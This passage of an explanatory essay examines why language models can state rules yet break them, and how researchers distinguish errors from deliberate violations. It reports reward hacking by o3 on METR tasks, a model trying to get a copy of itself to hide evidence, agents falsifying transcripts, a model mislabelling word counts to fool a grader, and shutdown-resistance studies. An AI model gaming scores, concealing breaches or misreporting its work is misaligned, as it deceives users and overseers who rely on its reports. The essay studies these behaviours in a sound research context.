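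Lawsen also reported that models did well when he asked them for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. A correct program states the rule completely, but a computer applies it. The result therefore shows that the models could state the rule, which Apple's researchers hadn't denied, but not whether they could follow it for hundreds of steps. The program is still the better answer for someone who only needs the puzzle solved.

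### Three explanations of the gap

Suppose again that the shop's agent states the €50 limit and then refunds €80. It may *lack the capacity* to apply the limit, because it has learned to repeat such sentences but not to compare a payment with them. It may *have the capacity but not use it*, because nothing prompts it to check the limit when it makes the payment. Or the network may *represent the limit without that representation determining the action*. In that case, something inside the agent marks the payment as too large, but another influence, such as a strong habit of pleasing customers, determines what it does.

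| Test | Capacity absent | Not called on | Represented but not steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the limit just before the payment | Little change | The agent keeps to it | Little change |
| Ask whether this €80 refund is allowed | Often wrong | Right | Right |
| Probe the activations during the payment for "over the limit" | No signal | No signal without a reminder | Signal present |

As with beliefs, finding the signal isn't enough, and researchers would also have to strengthen it and see whether the payment stops.

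*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports a version of the reminder test that uses stories like one in which a woman takes a can of crisps to the checkout without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what such a person knew 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted what she would do next only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%. The model must often have answered correctly that a person didn't know something, yet predicted that she would act on it.

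A reminder about the person's state of mind raised the score to 63.2%. This favours the explanation that the model had an ability it wasn't using, though 63.2% is still not far above guessing. Saxena and colleagues warn that recovery doesn't prove the knowledge was in the model all along, and that failure to recover doesn't prove a lasting deficit. Worked examples improved the model's predictions about behaviour but lowered its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable, from 26.2% to 14.0%.

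Two of the explanations fit different parts of Li, Krishnan and Padman's results. The models' own answers recovered much of the lost accuracy, so part of the problem was that the models didn't use what they could read. The remaining errors may come from an inability to combine facts. The success of ordinary code doesn't count against that explanation, because the code combined the facts for the models.

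*Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* offers suggestive evidence for the explanation that a model represents a rule but doesn't use it to choose its actions. In atomic chess, a capture sets off an explosion that removes neighbouring pieces, so some good moves in ordinary chess become disastrous. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played worse moves under the atomic rules than under the standard ones in the same positions, and more reasoning narrowed the difference without removing it. Sometimes a model's written reasoning identified a move as bad under the atomic rules, and the model played it anyway. The evidence would be stronger if someone had also found that judgment in the model's activations.

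Different errors by the same agent may need different explanations. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failed robot runs fit none of the three, because the agent was apparently trying to follow the rule but couldn't control the arm.

### Ryle, and whether people are any different

A system can recite a rule and fail to apply it, which would not have surprised the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he argues that we would say a boy learning chess knows how to play if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one, even if he can't state the rules. We wouldn't say this of a boy who could only recite them.

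Ryle was attacking the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then carrying it out. His argument is a regress:

1. Suppose that doing something intelligently requires first considering a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule, and seeing that it applies here, is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. So it would require considering a further rule, about how to apply the first one, and so on without end.
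4. Nobody could ever act intelligently, which is absurd, so the supposition is false.

On this view, adding sentences to a prompt can't by itself give a model the ability to apply them, because the model would also have to apply each new sentence, such as "treat goodwill credits as refunds".

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's conclusion in 2001. They argued that people can use what they know without first considering it, so Ryle's regress does not arise. Knowing how to ride a bicycle, they said, is knowing in a practical manner that a particular way of riding is a way for you to do it. On their view, knowing how is a kind of knowing that, but practical knowledge still differs from merely verbal knowledge. Someone who accepts this can say that the shop's agent has only the verbal kind.

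Children show a similar gap between stating a rule and following it. In 1996, Zelazo, Frye and Rapus had three-year-olds sort cards by colour and then told them to sort by shape instead. Many kept sorting by colour, even though they could correctly answer questions about where each shape should go in the new game. By about five, most children switch without trouble. Anyone who takes this gap as proof that a system has no grasp of rules would have to conclude the same about three-year-olds.

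The gap matters more in language models because we don't know where to expect it. We know roughly at what age and in what conditions people have trouble switching rules, but users have no similar guide for a model that follows one made-up rule and neglects another on the same task.

The experiment with children also had a flaw that tests of AI systems can share. In 2001, Munakata and Yerys pointed out that the questions had been easier than the sorting. A child sorting a red truck by shape has to ignore its colour, but the question "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" doesn't mention colour. When Munakata and Yerys asked where the *red* trucks go, the children did about as badly on the questions as on the sorting.

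The shop's manager can apply the same correction. Asking the agent "What is the refund limit?" is like asking where trucks go. The harder question is whether this upset customer may have €80 as a goodwill credit. If the agent says no and then pays, its action contradicts its answer. If it says yes, there is no contradiction, because it has failed to apply the limit even in its answer.

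## Telling an error from a violation

If the shop's agent says that an upset customer can't have an €80 goodwill credit and then pays it anyway, the contradiction doesn't prove a deliberate violation. The agent may never have considered the limit while making the payment.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar contradictions in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. When asked to write a fast program for a calculation, o3 submitted code that returned an answer the scoring software had already worked out. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to exploit the scoring adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

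The frequency varied widely. METR caught o3 exploiting the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, where o3 could read the whole scoring program. People who did METR's tasks also earned more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who did anything similar. (On rare occasions people cheated more simply, for instance by not starting their clock on time.)

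### Four conditions

Older cases of reward hacking were easier to classify. An AI that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what people wanted from the game, so it couldn't have known that it was exploiting the scoring. Modern models can describe what their users want, so they might know when they are exploiting a scoring system.

To justify calling a breach a violation, we need evidence that the agent had access to the rule, that it represented the rule when it acted, that the rule made a difference to what it did, and that it could have complied. For the €80 payment, the evidence might look like this:

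| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had access to the rule | It answers that this €80 credit is over the limit | Nobody told it the limit |
| It represented the rule when it paid | Its reasoning before the payment mentions the limit | A reminder just before the payment is enough to stop it |
| The rule made a difference | It leaves the payment out of its report only when there is a limit | It acts in exactly the same way when there is no limit |
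| It could have complied | It can refuse, or ask the manager | The software offers it only full refunds |

In some of METR's cases, it is doubtful that the model had access to the rule. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that exploiting the scoring was in line with the user's intentions. METR suggests that models may treat some tests as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. If the instructions asked only for the highest score, o3 may have had no rule to break.

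An agent can also have a rule in its instructions and lose track of it. One task allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones, which tended to score well. METR couldn't tell whether the models were breaking the instructions to score better (a violation, in Reason's terms) or had forgotten them (a lapse), so it left this task out of its list of reward hacking.

It makes sense to require that a rule affected the conduct that broke it, because people who knowingly break a rule usually take it into account, for example by hiding what they did. METR (2026) mentions incidents in its evaluation of OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment is hard to explain unless something in the system registered that people would object, although a model could also have learned the pattern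 from stories about wrongdoers.

METR's experiment on this point with o3 is harder to interpret. METR added one of four instructions to a task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when told that the task helped scientists with research that had real-world consequences, though METR expects the story looked contrived to the model. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a separate test of five models, found that o3 did this most, often despite an instruction not to.

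An agent that knows the rule and doesn't care about it would break it, but so would an agent with a trained habit that the instruction doesn't affect. A tester could distinguish the two by making the honest solution score as well as the exploit. An agent that broke the rule to score higher would then have no reason to break it, while a habit would probably persist.

An agent that is unable to apply a limit can't violate it. But an agent can sometimes comply without doing the task well. o3 could have submitted a slower program and accepted a lower score, and an agent given an impossible task can say so.

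A single run can contain both an error and an attempted violation. On one programming task, agents often wrongly assumed they could access the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but wasn't sure it was cheating, because there were no answers to read. The false assumption was an error, but writing the code could still have been an attempt to cheat.

### Whether an admission shows earlier knowledge

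The ten answers of "no" are weaker evidence than they look. METR asked its question after o3 had written the plan, so the plan was part of o3's input and o3 could evaluate it as it would anyone else's. If a manager shows a clerk a refund he gave last week and he says "that was over the limit", she learns that he can apply the limit now, but not whether he thought of it when he gave the refund.

As a control, testers could show the same plan to a fresh copy of o3 and present it as someone else's work. If the copy also answered "no" every time, the original answers would show only that o3 can judge such plans, not that it was judging this one while writing it. Testers should also ask the question after honest runs, in case o3 answers "no" to anything that sounds like an accusation. O3 defended its conduct on some tasks, which suggests that it doesn't always do this.

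The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence. METR built a classifier to detect reasoning about exploiting the scoring, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier requests to o3. METR read the highest-rated cases and confirmed that they contained such reasoning, which closely matched the strategy o3 described in its output. So o3 represented these plans in advance. This is good evidence that the exploits were not accidents, but a model can deliberately plan an exploit without registering that a rule forbids it.

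Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They inferred from the agents' messages and written reasoning that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how a test's scorer worked, not at stealing the test's answers. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, so even records from the time of an incident need checking.

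Investigators can't answer some questions about motive from records alone. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would have to recreate the situation, change it and see what the agent does.

### Training a model to report its own breaches

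OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model's admissions more dependable. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to add a "confession" after its answer, listing the instructions the answer should have followed and stating whether it did. During training, a separate model rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the answer, so the model was not penalized for admitting a breach.

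On tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of breaches it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it did so in 200 of 1,000 cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 44 of those 200 breaches, or 22%.

The 4.4% also leaves out false confessions. If the model wrongly confessed in 10% of the 800 cases in which it had complied, it would make 80 false confessions alongside the 156 true ones, so about a third of its confessions would be false. Anyone who wants to use a confession as evidence needs both rates.

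In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was easy to fool. The model fooled the judge more and more often with its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it was confessing to nearly all its breaches.

In one published example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. Before answering, the model wrote that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, and later confessed that the counts were wrong. In the published letter, the first and third sentences are both labelled 12 but have 11 and 20 words. OpenAI describes the labels as a trick to fool the grader.

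The miscounting may have been an error that the model couldn't avoid. The labels look more like a violation, because the model had already written that the counts might be wrong and could have told the user. Its later confession adds little evidence, since a model can recount the words afterwards.

Confessions also worked when the model had written no reasoning before its answer, so they may often come from rereading the answer. That makes them useful for finding breaches but weak evidence of what the model represented earlier. OpenAI attributes nearly all the breaches that models didn't confess to genuine confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions, which would make them errors. But the lack of a confession doesn't show this, because a model hiding a breach wouldn't confess either.

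### How the classification changes a measurement

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with detected cheating.

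| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The figures differ because testers can count cheating in different ways. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the tester discards those runs.

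Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts runs in which the model cheats as failures, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. This is the right choice for a customer who wants the work done as specified, but it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have succeeded without cheating. Discarding the runs avoids assuming that it would have failed, but this left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

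METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other test results and the long-term trend. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions.

METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test and using strategies that the task disallows. It doesn't mention intention, so a run counts as cheating even if the model misunderstood what the task allowed. This is an advantage for measuring capability, because METR can report all three figures without deciding whether GPT-5.6 Sol violated anything. But a reader deciding whether to trust the model still needs to know whether it did.

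### The parallel with ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that researchers are too quick to see intention in AI misbehaviour. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They compare attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language with research on AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want a system to have.

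When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her trainers admired the new phrase, but she may have just signed "water" and then "bird". Herb Terrace, who studied signing in another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, at first shared the excitement. When he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had unconsciously been prompting the right ones. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat", which a chimpanzee could do by signing until the orange arrived.

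Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in research on scheming. They say it often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, doesn't define what would count as scheming, and describes results in mental terms that the evidence doesn't support. In one study, researchers reported that models "hacked" chess games against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for o3, which tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that a model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when such moves may simply be bad ones.

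They also object to giving a model conflicting instructions and calling its choice disobedience. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it also learns that another is better, and nobody would find that sinister. When the conflict is between finishing a task and shutting itself down, the same wavering is called "resisting shutdown". They argue that to show deception, researchers must establish that the model gave false information while internally representing the truth.

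One reply is that a single case can show that a model is *able* to hide a breach, which matters to anyone worried about the worst that could happen. Summerfield and colleagues answer that one case doesn't show how likely the model is to do it again. Another reply is that the stakes justify acting on weak evidence. They answer that the stakes shouldn't change how we assess the evidence, which is correct about what to believe. But a manager who thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent deliberately exceeds the limit can sensibly restrict its access to payments without concluding that it does. They concede a third point, that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve quickly, so waiting for perfect experiments has a downside.

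METR's work on o3 meets some of these demands, because METR counted the exploits, repeated its question and varied the instructions. Its tasks also didn't include a story designed to tempt the model, except in the version about helping scientists. But METR had no control to compare with o3's ten answers of "no".

### Systematic and erratic failures

Summerfield and colleagues compare a model with a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. One wrong call could be an error, so we need to look for a pattern. A player with poor eyesight would also call some bad serves in, whereas a cheat's wrong calls would all favour him.

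Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look for patterns without attributing intentions. They run a model many times on the same task and divide its error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and *variance* measures how widely its results scatter around their own average. For numerical results,

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},$$

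where the error is the average squared distance from the right result. The share of the error that comes from variance is the *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time and 1 if its failures are pure scatter.

Suppose the right refund is €50 and three agents each handle the request four times.

| Payments (€) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
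|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| 20, 80, 20, 80 | 50 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 1 |
| 60, 80, 60, 80 | 70 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 0.2 |

The first two agents have the same error but need different remedies. Averaging several attempts would correct the agent that alternates between €20 and €80, but not the one that always pays €80.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were also more erratic but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more erratic on the hardest ones,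 although that trend was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance and left the bias unchanged, but averaging can't reverse payments an agent has already made.

Hägele and colleagues suggest from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation of why answers scatter more with longer reasoning. For many questions, short arguments may be able to make only one or two answers plausible, while long arguments can make several plausible. The scatter would then come from the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

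*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper measures variance as a share of a model's error, regardless of how large the error is. A model with tiny errors could count as highly incoherent because almost all of its error is variance, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that a model with such tiny errors would be a much better position to be in. Another reply from the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI safety. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of erratic failure with different causes and remedies.

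*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* also argues that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a tendency to pursue the wrong thing. This objection matters most for identifying violations. A model that always answers "France" when asked for the world champions has high bias and no variance, but it hasn't broken any rule on purpose.

The measure can also make deliberate breaches look like accidents. Suppose a payment is scored 1 if it exceeds the limit and 0 if it doesn't. For an agent that exceeds the limit in a share $p$ of its attempts, the squared bias is $p^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the error is $p$, so the error-incoherence is $1-p$. An agent that overpays once in a hundred attempts therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99, whether it overpays deliberately or by accident. To tell which, the manager would have to look at when it overpays. If it overpays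 only customers who are about to rate it, and stops when the shop abolishes ratings, accident is a poor explanation.
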